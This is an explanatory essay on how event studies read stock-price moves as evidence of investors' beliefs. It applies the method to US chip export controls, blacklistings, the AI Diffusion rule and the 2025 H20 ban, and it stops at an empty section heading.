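# What market reactions reveal about investors' beliefs on AI policy and AI capabilities

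## How a price change is read as evidence of belief

The price of a share, a bond or a betting contract depends on what investors expect it to pay. When news changes those expectations, investors trade and the price moves, often within minutes. For decades, economists have used these price changes to measure how investors judge mergers, taxes and elections. More recently, they have applied the same methods to government limits on exports of the chips that train AI models, laws that regulate AI, and releases of new AI models. Price changes are useful evidence because investors have money at stake. A fund manager who thinks a chip rule will cost a chipmaker a tenth of its profits has a reason to sell its shares that day, even if nobody asks for their opinion.

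A price move on the day of a chip rule or a model release usually reveals less about investors' beliefs than the headline suggests. "Chipmaker falls 6% after export rule" describes two things that happened on the same day. To infer a belief from the price move, a researcher has to estimate what the share would have done without the news and how much of the news investors had already expected. Economists have good tools for the first estimate, so most of the difficulty is in the second.

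### The event study, step by step

An event study compares an asset's price change around a dated piece of news with the change expected without that news. MacKinlay's standard introduction, *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), traces the approach to a 1933 paper on stock splits. The method took its modern form in the late 1960s and has changed little since.

The researcher begins by fixing the event and the event window, meaning the days over which to measure the price change. The window normally includes the day after the announcement as well as the day itself, because a good deal of news comes out after the stock market has closed. Next comes the comparison. The usual choice is the market model, a straight line fitted to the share's past daily returns:

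R = a + b·Rm + e

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return of the whole market, which researchers usually measure with a broad index such as the S&P 500. The constant a is the share's average return on days when the market is flat, b measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and e is the part of the return that the other terms don't explain. The researcher estimates a and b from earlier days, often 120 to 250 of them, ending before the event window opens so that the event doesn't affect the estimate of normal behaviour.

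The abnormal return, R − (a + b·Rm), is the part of the share's return that the market's movement does not explain. The cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over the event window.

In an invented example, a chip designer's share has a = 0.05%, b = 1.5, and unexplained daily noise with a standard deviation of 2%. The government announces an export rule on day 0.

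| | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | −1.0% | −1.45% | −6.45% | −5.0% |
| Day 1 | +0.4% | +0.65% | −0.35% | −1.0% |

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is −6.0%. To judge whether that is unusual, the researcher divides it by the noise expected over two days, which is 2% times the square root of two, or about 2.8%. The ratio is −2.1. Chance alone produces a ratio beyond ±1.96 about one time in twenty, so the fall is barely statistically significant by the usual convention.

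That result is fragile. Kothari and Warner (2006) point out in *Econometrics of Event Studies* that shares tend to be more volatile around events than in the quiet period used to measure their normal volatility, which makes reactions look more significant than they are. If the true daily noise around the announcement were 3%, the ratio would drop to −1.4, and chance could plausibly explain the reaction. The market return is also a problem. If chip companies make up a large part of the index, some of the 1% market fall on day 0 is itself an effect of the rule, but the model subtracts it as an ordinary market movement.

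### Only the surprise moves the price

MacKinlay's illustration uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. He sorted them by how far earnings departed from analysts' forecasts. Companies that beat the forecast by more than 2.5% had an average abnormal return of about +0.97% on the day of the announcement. The average was −0.68% for companies that missed by more than 2.5%, and −0.09%, indistinguishable from zero, for those near the forecast. The first group had already gained an abnormal 1.0% over the previous twenty trading days, about as much as it gained on the day.

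The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose a firm is worth 100 without a rule and 90 with it, and investors give the rule a 70% chance. The share then trades at 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 100 = 93. When the government adopts the rule the price goes to 90, a fall of 3. In general, if the rule would cut the firm's value by V and investors already gave it probability p, adoption moves the price by

(1 − p)·V

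If a government plan would cut a share's value from 100 to 90, and investors think the plan is 70% likely, the share trades at 93. It then falls by 3 points, or about 3%, if the government goes ahead, and rises by 7 points if the government drops the plan.

One price move cannot reveal both p, the probability investors gave a rule before it was announced, and V, the rule's full effect on the price. A 3% fall fits a 10% loss that investors thought 70% likely, a 4% loss they thought 25% likely, or a 30% loss they thought 90% likely, which are very different beliefs about how much the rule matters. *What Were the Odds?* (Langer and Lemoine, 2020) concludes more generally that an event study by itself gives only a lower bound on an event's full effect, and that the bound becomes arbitrarily loose as p approaches one.

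Treating a small price change as a sign that an event was unimportant can be badly misleading, because investors may have already expected the event. Langer and Lemoine studied 13 meetings of OPEC, the cartel of oil-producing countries. The meetings of December 2015 and June 2016 had little visible effect on oil markets, and a researcher running a standard event study would have concluded that they were unimportant. But investors had largely expected the outcome, a failure to agree on production quotas. When Langer and Lemoine corrected for this, the two meetings ranked among the more important ones in the sample. A flat share price on the day of a chip rule could be misread in the same way.

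MacKinlay lists regulation among the less successful applications of event studies, because politicians debate a regulatory change for months and prices adjust gradually as adoption becomes more likely. Researchers who studied US merger rules in the 1980s tried to avoid this problem by choosing dates on which the odds of passage shifted, but still found mostly insignificant results. The rules may not have mattered to shareholders, or no single date may have brought a large enough surprise to measure.

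### What a second observation adds

A reversal can help in estimating V and p. Suppose the government later withdraws the chip rule and no investor expected it. The share price rises from 90 back to 100, so V is 10, and the earlier 3-point fall implies that p was 0.7.

But investors may also have partly expected the reversal. If they had already given withdrawal a 40% chance, the share stood at 94 beforehand and rises by only 6 on the news. A researcher who took that 6 for all of V would infer p = 0.5. In that case the reversal only improves the lower bound, since V is at least 6 and p was therefore at least 0.5. The withdrawal also has to restore the old situation. If investors expect the government to bring the rule back in six months, or if the new licence carries a fee, the price will not return to where it was.

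A prediction market gives p, the probability of an event before its outcome is known, more directly. Its contracts pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if the event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) divides the share's price change when the event happens by (1 − p) to recover V, the event's full effect on the share price. When news changes the probability without settling the outcome, the paper divides by the change in probability instead.

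The main demonstration uses the 2004 US presidential election between George W. Bush and John Kerry. In the afternoon, leaked exit polls cut Bush's chances by about 30 percentage points, and S&P 500 futures fell about 0.7%. This implies that the futures would be worth 2.3% more under Bush than under Kerry. During the evening count, Bush's chances rose by 65 points and the futures rose 1.3%, which implies a similar difference of 2.0%. The average over all half-hour intervals was 2.1%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

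Snowberg and colleagues then estimated what a researcher without the prediction market might have found. They combined three natural starting times, three natural ending times and three plausible guesses at Bush's prior chances of winning (30%, 50% and 90%). The 27 estimates range from −7.5% to +12.8%. Only one equals 2.1%, and changing the window alone was enough to flip the sign.

The estimates based on the 90% guess are the least reliable. Dividing by (1 − p) multiplies the noise along with the signal, so at p = 0.9 an unrelated price movement of half a percent looks like an effect of five percent. This problem affects any study of an event that investors strongly expected, even if p is known exactly.

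Where no prediction contract exists, options can sometimes be used instead. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose that price is so high that the option is worth something only if a particular event happens. If the option costs 60 cents the day before the event and five dollars the day after, with nothing else changed, investors had put the event's probability at 12%, the ratio of the two prices. Langer and Lemoine applied a statistical version of this idea to the Republican sweep of the 2016 US elections and also got 12%. Prediction markets, bookmakers and poll-based models had given probabilities from 7% to 26%. Their estimate implies that the full effect of that election on share prices was about 15% larger than standard event studies had reported.

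### Other reasons for a price to move

Leaks are the most obvious threat, since a rule that a newspaper described a week early is no longer news on its official date. Researchers can start the window earlier to include the leak, but a longer window makes the price reaction harder to detect. Kothari and Warner calculate that if a 10% abnormal return falls on one known day, a test on only six shares of average volatility will detect it essentially every time. If the same 10% is spread over six months, a test on 200 shares will detect it only 65% of the time.

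A longer window also lets in more confounding news, meaning other news that moves prices. On the night of the 2006 US congressional elections, for example, US stocks drifted down when the Democrats won the House of Representatives. Little surprise remained in that result, and a researcher who divided the drift by the remaining surprise would have estimated that the Democrats' win lowered stocks by more than 2%. The next day Donald Rumsfeld resigned as defence secretary and stocks rose. If the window had included the resignation, the same researcher would have estimated that the House result raised stocks by more than 2%. Snowberg and colleagues matched the market's movements to those of the prediction contracts over short intervals through the night. They found no detectable effect from the House result and a fall of about 0.2% from the change of control in the Senate.

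Another problem is the shortage of events. MacKinlay says that tests on a single event observation are unlikely to be useful. In his calculations, with noise of 2%, a true effect of 2% on one firm shows up as significant only 17% of the time. With twenty firms it shows up 99% of the time, provided that the firms' noise is independent. That condition is hard to meet for AI policy, because an export rule hits every chipmaker on the same day, and so does anything else that moves chip shares that day. Twenty chipmakers are then much closer to one observation than to twenty. The standard remedy is to pool them into a portfolio and compare its movement with the portfolio's own past variation, which gives a realistic, though often wide, margin of error.

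The market model can also fail on the days that attract attention, because an error in b is harmless when the market barely moves but can create a large false effect when it moves sharply. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) revisits a 2016 study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues of the news, in November 2008, that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. Shares of financial firms connected to Geithner seemed to jump. A simple comparison with unconnected financial firms puts the gain at 2.6% for firms that appeared in Geithner's meeting schedule. But the S&P 500 rose by more than 6% on each of the first two days, and the connected firms had an average b of 1.43, against 0.83 for the others. On a day when the market rises 6.5%, that gap of 0.6 produces a difference in returns of almost 4%, even if the news had no effect.

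Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu prefer a synthetic control, a weighted portfolio of other shares whose past returns track those of the affected firms. When the portfolio is drawn from all US-listed common stocks, the estimated effect falls to 0.4% and is no longer significant. When it is drawn only from financial firms, an effect of 1.6% remains, so the result still depends on a judgement about which firms are the right comparison. They still accept the older method for short windows, and for events whose timing is unrelated to market conditions, because it gives much the same results as theirs in those cases.

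### Probabilities, risk and belief

Even when a price move clearly results from one piece of news, it can have two explanations. A share falls if investors expect lower profits. It also falls if they expect the same profits but have become less willing to bear risk, and so will pay less for it. Frightening news can cause both changes at once.

Probabilities inferred from prices also mix investors' beliefs with how much they value money in each outcome. Suppose investors believe that an event has a 20% chance of happening and would leave them much poorer, so that an extra dollar would be worth 1.5 times as much to them if it happens as if it doesn't. They will pay more than 20 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, because it works as insurance. The price would be (0.2 × 1.5) / (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1), or about 27 cents. Economists call this 27% the risk-neutral probability,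 and here it is higher than the 20% chance investors believe the event has.

Langer and Lemoine note that the risk-neutral probability is the right one to use in the (1 − p)·V formula, since share prices contain the same insurance premium. A researcher can therefore correct an event study for anticipation without knowing what investors believe. However, the premium means that p can differ from investors' actual estimate. The difference should be tiny for a rule that affects one company, but it could be large for news that could make most people much richer or poorer, as some AI news might. The price alone doesn't show how much of p is belief and how much is premium.

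Mispricing is another concern, and Kothari and Warner explain why no test can rule it out completely. Every event study jointly tests the claim that the news had no effect and the claim that the model of normal returns is correct, so a strange result may mean that either one is wrong. A study of beliefs can still tolerate some mispricing. If investors misread a technical report and sell, the fall in price is good evidence of what they believed, even though it is poor evidence about AI. Selling for reasons unrelated to the news is a bigger problem, as when a fund has to raise cash on the day a model comes out.

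### One firm or the whole economy

An abnormal return measures a share's move relative to the market, so it can miss a belief that moves all shares together. If the release of a new AI model led investors to expect every company's profits to grow by 2%, and all shares rose by 2%, a share that usually moves one-for-one with the market (b = 1) would show an abnormal return of about zero, because the market model subtracts the market-wide rise.

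A long-short portfolio buys the shares most exposed to something and sells the least exposed. Movements common to both cancel, so the portfolio cannot show whether shares as a whole rose or fell. Snowberg and colleagues discuss a 2006 study in this style by Seema Jayachandran, on the week in 2001 when Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party and gave Democrats control of the US Senate. Companies with Democratic ties gained relative to companies with Republican ties, but the study could not show whether shares as a whole had gained or lost from the switch.

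Measuring beliefs about the whole economy requires prices that cover the whole economy, and those prices respond to every kind of news. Using data from a longer period does not solve this, because causation can also run from the economy to the election. A healthy economy raises share prices and helps the incumbent president. When Snowberg and colleagues regressed the S&P 500 on Bush's chances over the entire 2004 campaign, they estimated effects as high as 24%, compared with 2% on election night. Election night avoids this problem because people have already voted, so the count can change only expectations.

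### What each instrument can carry

Share prices reflect investors' beliefs about the profits that will reach a company's owners. They are the best instrument for identifying winners and losers, but they leave out whatever goes to workers, customers or firms without listed shares. Event studies also work on bonds with little modification, as MacKinlay notes. Government bond yields respond to expectations about growth, inflation and risk across the economy, but the theory linking yields to how investors value future income makes their direction hard to interpret. Option prices depend on how far the underlying price might move and by when, so they contain information about the size and timing of expected news, including how much extra variance investors attach to a known date. Prediction markets come closest to giving a bare probability, but only for events that somebody has written a contract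 on. Langer and Lemoine add that trading can be thin and that bettors may not think like the people who set share prices. Researchers usually build policy uncertainty indexes by counting the share of news articles that use certain words. These indexes can cover vague, slow-moving worries that no contract describes, but they measure what journalists write about rather than the prices investors pay.

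## Blacklists and chip export rules, 2018 to January 2025

The US government restricts technology exports to China in two main ways. It can blacklist a Chinese company, so that American firms need a licence to sell to it, or it can restrict a type of product, such as AI chips above a certain speed, for every buyer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues both kinds of restriction.

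Blacklistings are much easier to study than industry-wide rules. They happen often, and each one affects a particular set of suppliers, so a researcher can average over many events and compare firms that were affected with similar firms that were not. An industry-wide rule affects every chipmaker on the same day, and BIS has issued only a few. The rules on AI chips are better known, but the evidence on how investors interpreted them is much weaker.

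### When a customer is blacklisted

The most important blacklist is the Entity List. American firms need a licence to sell controlled goods to a listed organisation, and BIS usually presumes that it will refuse. The list dates from 1997 and first covered organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction. BIS later used it against large technology companies, including the telecoms firm Huawei in May 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in December 2020. According to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024.

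*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of how these listings affected American companies. It covers every Chinese addition, collected by hand, to the Entity List and two related lists. One is for military users, and the other, the milder Unverified List, is for organisations whose use of American goods BIS could not check. Together the lists held 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes.

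The economists identified their suppliers using a commercial database of customer and supplier relationships, built from company filings, press releases and news reports. It linked 92 of the listed organisations to 358 American suppliers, about half of which had a relationship that overlapped with the listing. Matching these to share prices left 156 suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022. Some suppliers appear more than once, because they sold to several listed firms or because BIS later added subsidiaries it had missed. The economists counted a second event for the same supplier only if it came at least six months after the first.

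The economists estimated normal returns using data from 150 to 50 days before each announcement. They used extensions of the market model that also account for the typical returns of small companies and of companies with low share prices relative to their book value. They then summed the abnormal returns from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after it.

The suppliers' shares had an average abnormal return of −2.5%. Most of the fall came within a few days, and it did not reverse over the following weeks. By the second day after the announcement, the cumulative abnormal return was −2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.8% to −1.5%. There is little sign of leaks, since the average abnormal return in the ten days before the announcement was −0.6%, with an interval from −1.5% to +0.3%. However, one of the two models shows a significant fall on the day before, so some news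 may have got out early.

Investors may have partly expected the listings, even though the suppliers' shares were flat in the ten days before them. The US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Huawei in January 2019, four months before BIS listed the company. If investors began to worry about a blacklisting then, part of the fall in the suppliers' shares came long before the event window opened. The 2.5% is therefore better read as a lower bound on what investors thought a listing would cost.

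Crosignani and colleagues convert the 2.5% fall into a loss of $857 million for the average supplier, then multiply by 156 suppliers to get their headline figure of $130 billion. This total is much rougher than the 2.5%. An average supplier that loses $857 million in a 2.5% fall must be worth about $34 billion, and an average that high probably depends on a few giants. If the giants' shares fell by less than 2.5%, because any one Chinese customer mattered less to them, the total is too high. But it could also be too low, because it counts each supplier once although there were 250 events. Counting every event at $857 million would give $214 billion.

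The 250 events are also not independent. When BIS listed Huawei, all of Huawei's American suppliers had their event on the same day. Less than a week earlier, the US had raised tariffs on Chinese goods and China had announced its retaliation, both inside the event window. The economists argue that tariffs are unlikely to explain their results, because they compare affected suppliers with similar firms that also export to China. This is a good defence of their findings on revenue and jobs, where they make that comparison, but it is less convincing for share prices, which they measure only against the general return models. A portfolio of other exporters to China would have been a better benchmark for May 2019.

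Alleged trade-secret theft was another source of confounding news. BIS listed some Chinese firms because prosecutors accused them of stealing an American company's trade secrets, and the theft itself might lower the victim's share price. The first version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), explains that the sample leaves out three such victims, including the memory-chip maker Micron.

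### Checking the forecast against the accounts

A share price falls when investors expect lower profits, but event studies rarely check whether profits then fell. Crosignani and colleagues checked by following affected suppliers from three years before a customer was blacklisted to three years after. They compared these suppliers with other American firms of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no blacklisted customers.

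The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison group, and their number of employees fell by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average for these firms. Banks made them fewer term loans, charged higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods, although credit lines did not change. Suppliers also ended relationships with Chinese customers that were not blacklisted 50% to 75% more often than before and formed about 60% to 68% fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared that more customers would be blacklisted or that a buyer would pass goods on to a blacklisted firm. They didn't replace the lost customers with new ones in the US or in allied countries.

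Investors were right about the direction. The size is harder to judge. A 2.5% fall in the share price is small next to a 25% fall in operating profit, but it makes sense if investors expected the loss to be temporary. If a company worth 30 times its annual profit loses a quarter of its profit for three years and then recovers fully, it loses three quarters of one year's profit, or 2.5% of its value. At 20 times profit, the loss is 3.75%. A permanent loss of a quarter of profits would cut the value by about 25%. This calculation ignores taxes, interest and anything investors had priced in earlier, but it suggests that they did not expect the damage to last. The suppliers' own investment spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that they did not expect lasting damage either. The study does not follow the firms long enough to show whether profits recovered.

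The check also depends partly on the share prices. When BIS listed the same Chinese customer several times, the economists kept the case in the revenue and jobs analysis only if the supplier's share price fell most at the first listing. This removed 17 of 156 cases. They report that including them gives similar but noisier results, so the selection probably doesn't create the finding, though it may make the falls in revenue and jobs look somewhat larger.

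Other research finds the same pattern. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary paper by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), finds that American suppliers' shares fell around Entity List announcements while those of Chinese suppliers rose. The US Census Bureau's *CTRL+EXP+DEL* finds that firms affected by American limits on exports to Russia in 2014 also exported less of other products and less to other countries.

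People on both sides of the policy debate have drawn more from the 2.5% than it can support. The figure is an average over twelve years of blacklistings, and many of the suppliers do not make chips. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrongly presents it as semiconductor firms' reaction to the chip rule of 7 October 2022. In *Back & Forth 5*, a later exchange, Macchiavelli, one of the study's four economists, used the findings to argue that export controls harm the firms whose technology they are meant to protect. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS replied that lost sales matter less than whether American firms stay ahead of foreign competitors. Share prices are partly relevant to that reply. If investors had expected a listing to hold back Chinese rivals and so raise a supplier's later profits, the 2.5% would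 already include that gain because it is a net figure, but it would not include the benefit to national security, which shareholders don't receive.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

In October 2022 BIS moved from blacklisting individual companies to restricting a whole technology. *Fortune* reported that American companies could no longer sell China advanced chips for AI and supercomputing, or the equipment to make newer chips (Carpenter 2022, *Chip companies are already slumping*). The ban also covered foreign companies whose advanced chips relied on American technology. KrASIA's *China chip sector shares tumble on US export curbs* reported that the rule also restricted "US persons" who supported Chinese chip development. The controls on chipmaking took effect the day BIS released the rule, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn.

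Chip shares fell around the world, and the losses soon passed $240 billion, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker Rout Engulfs TSMC, Samsung With $240 Billion Wiped Out* (2022). Unlike the $130 billion figure for blacklistings, this is a raw loss of market value, not adjusted for what the shares would have done anyway. Chip shares had already been falling that year, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, was down about 40% since January. Demand was collapsing after the pandemic boom, and Samsung, AMD and Micron had just issued forecasts or results far below expectations.

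AMD's warning came after the market closed on Thursday 6 October, so investors could first trade on it on Friday, the day of the rule. Strong US employment figures that day also raised fears of higher interest rates, and the S&P 500 fell 2.8%. The chip index fell 6.1% on Friday and more than 9% over the two trading days to Monday's close.

The S&P 500 lost about 3.5% over the two days. As a rough estimate, if chip shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market, they would have fallen by a little over 5% without any news of their own. That leaves about 4 percentage points of their fall for the export rule, AMD's warning and the industry's other bad news combined, and the rule could account for nearly all of that or very little.

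Asian share prices are no easier to interpret, partly because of the trading calendar. The table combines figures from Caixin, the Taipei Times (2022) and Philstar's *Asian chipmakers plunge after US unveils China export controls* (2022).

| Market | First trading after the rule | Share price changes | Other news in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Friday 7 October | Chip index −6.1% on the day, over −9% in two days | AMD's and Samsung's results, fall in the whole market |
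| Hong Kong | Monday 10 October | SMIC −4%, Hua Hong −9.4%, Shanghai Fudan −20% | Friday's global sell-off |
| Mainland China | Monday 10 October | Naura −10%, AMEC and ACM Research Shanghai over −16% | First trading after a week's holiday, weak holiday spending |
| Taiwan | Tuesday 11 October | TSMC about −8%, UMC over −6% | Two days of US losses, after a holiday on Monday |

Shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had their worst day since May 2021 on Tuesday, even though the company had just beaten revenue estimates. But Taiwan's market had closed on Friday before the US news came out and stayed shut on Monday, so Tuesday's price reflected two days of American losses. The South Korean won and the Taiwan dollar also fell, according to The Japan Times (2022), so some investors seem to have been selling those countries' assets in general.

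Investors in mainland China were trading for the first time after the week-long October holiday, so they were also reacting to other bad news. The 10% fall in Naura, a maker of chip equipment, was the most the exchange allows in a day, so the full reaction may have been larger. Naura was also affected by both the rule and a listing. BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List on the same Friday, as the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) told its members, and one of Naura's subsidiaries was among them. The share price alone does not show how much of the fall came from each restriction.

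SMIC fell by only 4%, although it was China's most important chipmaker and an obvious target. It had been on the Entity List for almost two years, so investors may already have priced in the loss of much of the business that the rule threatened. Companies that had been free to buy American tools until that Friday fell further, which fits this explanation, but SMIC's fall is evidence from only one company on one day.

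Differences between firms are more informative than the overall fall, because news that affects all chip shares largely cancels out. During Monday's trading, when AMD's warning was no longer new, the chip index was down 1.4%, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives. Lam Research, which makes the kind of equipment the rule restricted, was down 6.3%, and its competitor Applied Materials was down 4.1%. This is decent evidence that investors expected the rule to cost toolmakers more than the average chip company. Like any long-short comparison, it can't show how much they expected the rule to cost the industry as a whole, because losses shared by all chip companies cancel out too.

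Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, is the hardest case to interpret. Its shares fell 11% between Thursday's close and midday on Monday, and Carpenter put it among the firms that suffered for their ties to China. But BIS had already written to Nvidia in late August, telling it to get a licence before selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia disclosed the letter on 31 August, and its shares fell more than 7% the next day. For these chips, the October rule mostly turned the private instruction into a general regulation, which press reports in September had said BIS planned to do. A second, largely expected announcement should have moved the price less than the first. Since the October fall was larger, much of it was probably due to the market and the slump in the industry. The reaction to the August letter is therefore better evidence of how much investors thought the Chinese market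 for AI chips was worth to Nvidia.

The choice of window can even turn a measured loss into a gain. BNN Bloomberg's *Japanese Chip Stocks Outperform US Peers Amid China Export Curbs* (2022) reported that an index of Japanese chip shares rose 14% over October, more than four times the gain in the Philadelphia index. The Philadelphia index therefore also rose over the month, despite losing more than 9% in two days. These monthly gains don't show that export controls are good for chipmakers. The gap between the two countries' shares is more interesting, because Japanese toolmakers compete with American ones and the US rule restricted them less. But over a month, movements in the yen and many other factors could also have contributed to the gap.

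### Tighter rules, smaller reactions

BIS updated the rule on 17 October 2023 to close several gaps. Nvidia had been selling China the A800 and H800, two chips with slower chip-to-chip connections that kept them below the 2022 limits. The update changed how BIS measured performance, so both chips now needed a licence. It also required licences for exports to many more countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third parties.

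Nvidia fell by almost 5% that day. According to CSIS, the chip index fell 3% after the update and 8% after the original 2022 rule, and later recovered both times. CSIS does not state the period each figure covers, and its 8% lies between the one-day and two-day figures above.

The smaller fall in 2023 may mean that investors had become less worried about export controls, but three other differences would also have made it smaller. The 2023 update added less than the original rule. It was also less of a surprise, since, as *Will new AI chip restrictions threaten Nvidia stock performance* pointed out at the time, investors had known since the first rule that further limits were possible. Finally, demand had grown. In October 2022 chipmakers were struggling to find buyers, but a year later customers were queuing for Nvidia's AI chips, and Nvidia could sell a chip barred from China to someone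 else.

We can infer very little about the rule's effect from the index's recovery. If a rule permanently takes 3% off the value of chip shares and demand for AI then adds 30%, the shares will recover but still be worth less than they would have been without the rule. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Broadcom all closed well above their lowest prices of the day, but this is also hard to interpret. Investors may have worried less after reading the rule more carefully, or buyers may have wanted the shares at a lower price.

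When BIS tightened the controls again in December 2024, indexes of mainland Chinese chipmakers and materials suppliers rose about 2%, while the broad Shanghai index fell about 0.5%. Even Piotech, a toolmaker that BIS had just targeted, rose around 1%. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China's chip stocks gain ground despite latest US crackdown* (2024), investors had grown used to American restrictions and expected the targeted firms to receive state support or win sales that would otherwise have gone to foreign companies.

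The second explanation has some independent support. Crosignani and colleagues found that blacklisted Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number of suppliers overall. An export control can therefore raise the profits of a Chinese toolmaker while hurting the Chinese chipmaker that buys its tools. A rise in Chinese chip shares is weak evidence that investors thought the controls had failed. They may have expected China to end up with worse chips and more profitable toolmakers, or they may have been expecting a harsher rule.

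### The AI Diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion Framework, published on 13 January 2025, was the last major rule of the Biden administration and applied to many countries besides China. It divided the world into three groups. The US and 18 close allies could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. All other countries, including India, Israel and Saudi Arabia, faced limits on how much computing power they could import, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. The rule also introduced the first export controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that one aim was to reduce smuggling.

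Nvidia had publicly attacked the plan and, in theory, stood to lose a lot from it. Its shares fell by about 2%. The S&P 500 was nearly unchanged, so the abnormal return was also around −2%, which is small for Nvidia. If the standard deviation of its daily abnormal returns was 2.5%, which seems reasonable for the period, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 5 percentage points. The true effect of the day's news could have been anywhere from a 7% loss to a 3% gain.

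Suppose, though, that the 2% was entirely due to the rule. Investors may have expected the rule already, expected the government to reverse it, or thought it harmless. The surprise formula from the previous section extends easily to cover all three. Let p be the probability that investors gave publication beforehand, q the chance they gave the rule of surviving once published, and V the loss in Nvidia's value if the rule were certain to stay. The fall on publication is then

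(1 − p)·q·V

If the rule was a complete surprise and investors were sure it would last, V is 2% and the rule was nearly harmless. But a V of 10% would produce the same 2% fall if investors had been 80% sure of publication and certain the rule would last, or if publication was a complete surprise and they gave the rule a 20% chance of survival. The fall would also be 2% if they had put the chance of publication (p) at 50% and the chance of survival (q) at 40%, which seems at least as plausible as either extreme.

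Investors had heard about the rule before it was published. Bloomberg described the three groups of countries on 8 January, five days before publication. If that report moved Nvidia's price, the fall should have come on the next trading day. US exchanges were closed on 9 January to mourn former president Jimmy Carter, and on 10 January a strong jobs report pushed the S&P 500 down 1.5%. Nvidia fell 3% that day, which is about normal for a share that moves twice as much as the market. In October 2024 Bloomberg had also reported that officials were discussing country-by-country limits on AI chips, and Nvidia fell nearly 5% the next day. But ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, published very weak orders on the day of that fall. Part of the loss from the rule may well have come before January, but it can't be separated from the effect of ASML's news.

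Investors also had good reasons to doubt that the rule would last. Donald Trump was due to take office a week later, and most of the requirements would not apply until 15 May. But investors could not count on a reversal, because Trump's first administration had blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, and many Republicans wanted tighter controls on China. American export policy has changed direction so often since then that it is easy to exaggerate how predictable the outcome was. For example, Lawfare describes controls on Anthropic's leading AI models that the administration imposed in June 2026 and withdrew less than three weeks later.

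The argument that the rule would do Nvidia little harm rests on supply. Nvidia was selling every advanced AI chip it could get made, and the largest buyers were American cloud companies. If India or Saudi Arabia hit its limit, Nvidia could sell the chips in the United States instead. The rule would then have changed where data centres were built without much effect on Nvidia's sales for a year or two. Nvidia's protests don't disprove this, since it had reason to exaggerate the harm from a rule it hoped to stop. Investors who believed the argument should have marked down companies planning data centres in the middle group of countries more than Nvidia. A long-short portfolio of such companies would therefore be a better test of whether investors believed it than Nvidia's share price.

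On 7 May 2025 news organisations reported that the Trump administration planned to scrap the rule, and Nvidia rose about 3%. If the report caused the rise, investors had thought the rule might survive and would hurt Nvidia. They would have expected it to lower Nvidia's value by at least 3%, and by more if they had partly expected the news. But 3% is again close to an ordinary daily move for Nvidia. The government had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, so investors may also have taken the report as a sign of a softer line on exports in general. BIS confirmed the rescission on 13 May, two days before the rule would have taken effect. Nvidia rose more than 5% that day, but it had also just announced a large sale of chips to Saudi Arabia.

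A mix of two explanations, that investors partly expected the rule and that they doubted it would survive, fits the evidence somewhat better than indifference does. I would not put much weight on that ranking.

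## The H20 ban and its reversal, 2025 to 2026

The small price move after the AI Diffusion rule reflected both what investors had already expected and how much damage they thought the rule would do, and the two effects are hard to separate. The H20 ban provides more evidence because the US government stopped the sales in April 2025 and promised to allow them again three months later. The H20 is a slowed-down AI chip that Nvidia designed to meet American limits on exports to China. *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025) reports that analysts put shipments to China in 2024 at about $12 billion.

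### What investors knew on 15 April

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Investors learned this only from a regulatory filing that Nvidia made after the market closed on Tuesday 15 April, so Wednesday was the first full day of trading on the news. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) reported the news by 8:19 on Tuesday evening in New York. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips and supplies it could no longer use. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on its own chip for China.

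Accounts differ on how surprised investors were. Yahoo Finance Canada's *Nvidia stock falls again, market cap losses top $250 billion* reports that Wall Street was caught off guard, while Lim found analysts who had long expected tighter controls. Both could be right, since investors may have expected a ban eventually but not that week. There had even been signs of a reprieve. Associated Press' *Tech shares fall after Nvidia says new US controls on exports* quotes a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren about reports that the Commerce Department had paused its plan to restrict the H20.

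### The abnormal return, worked in full

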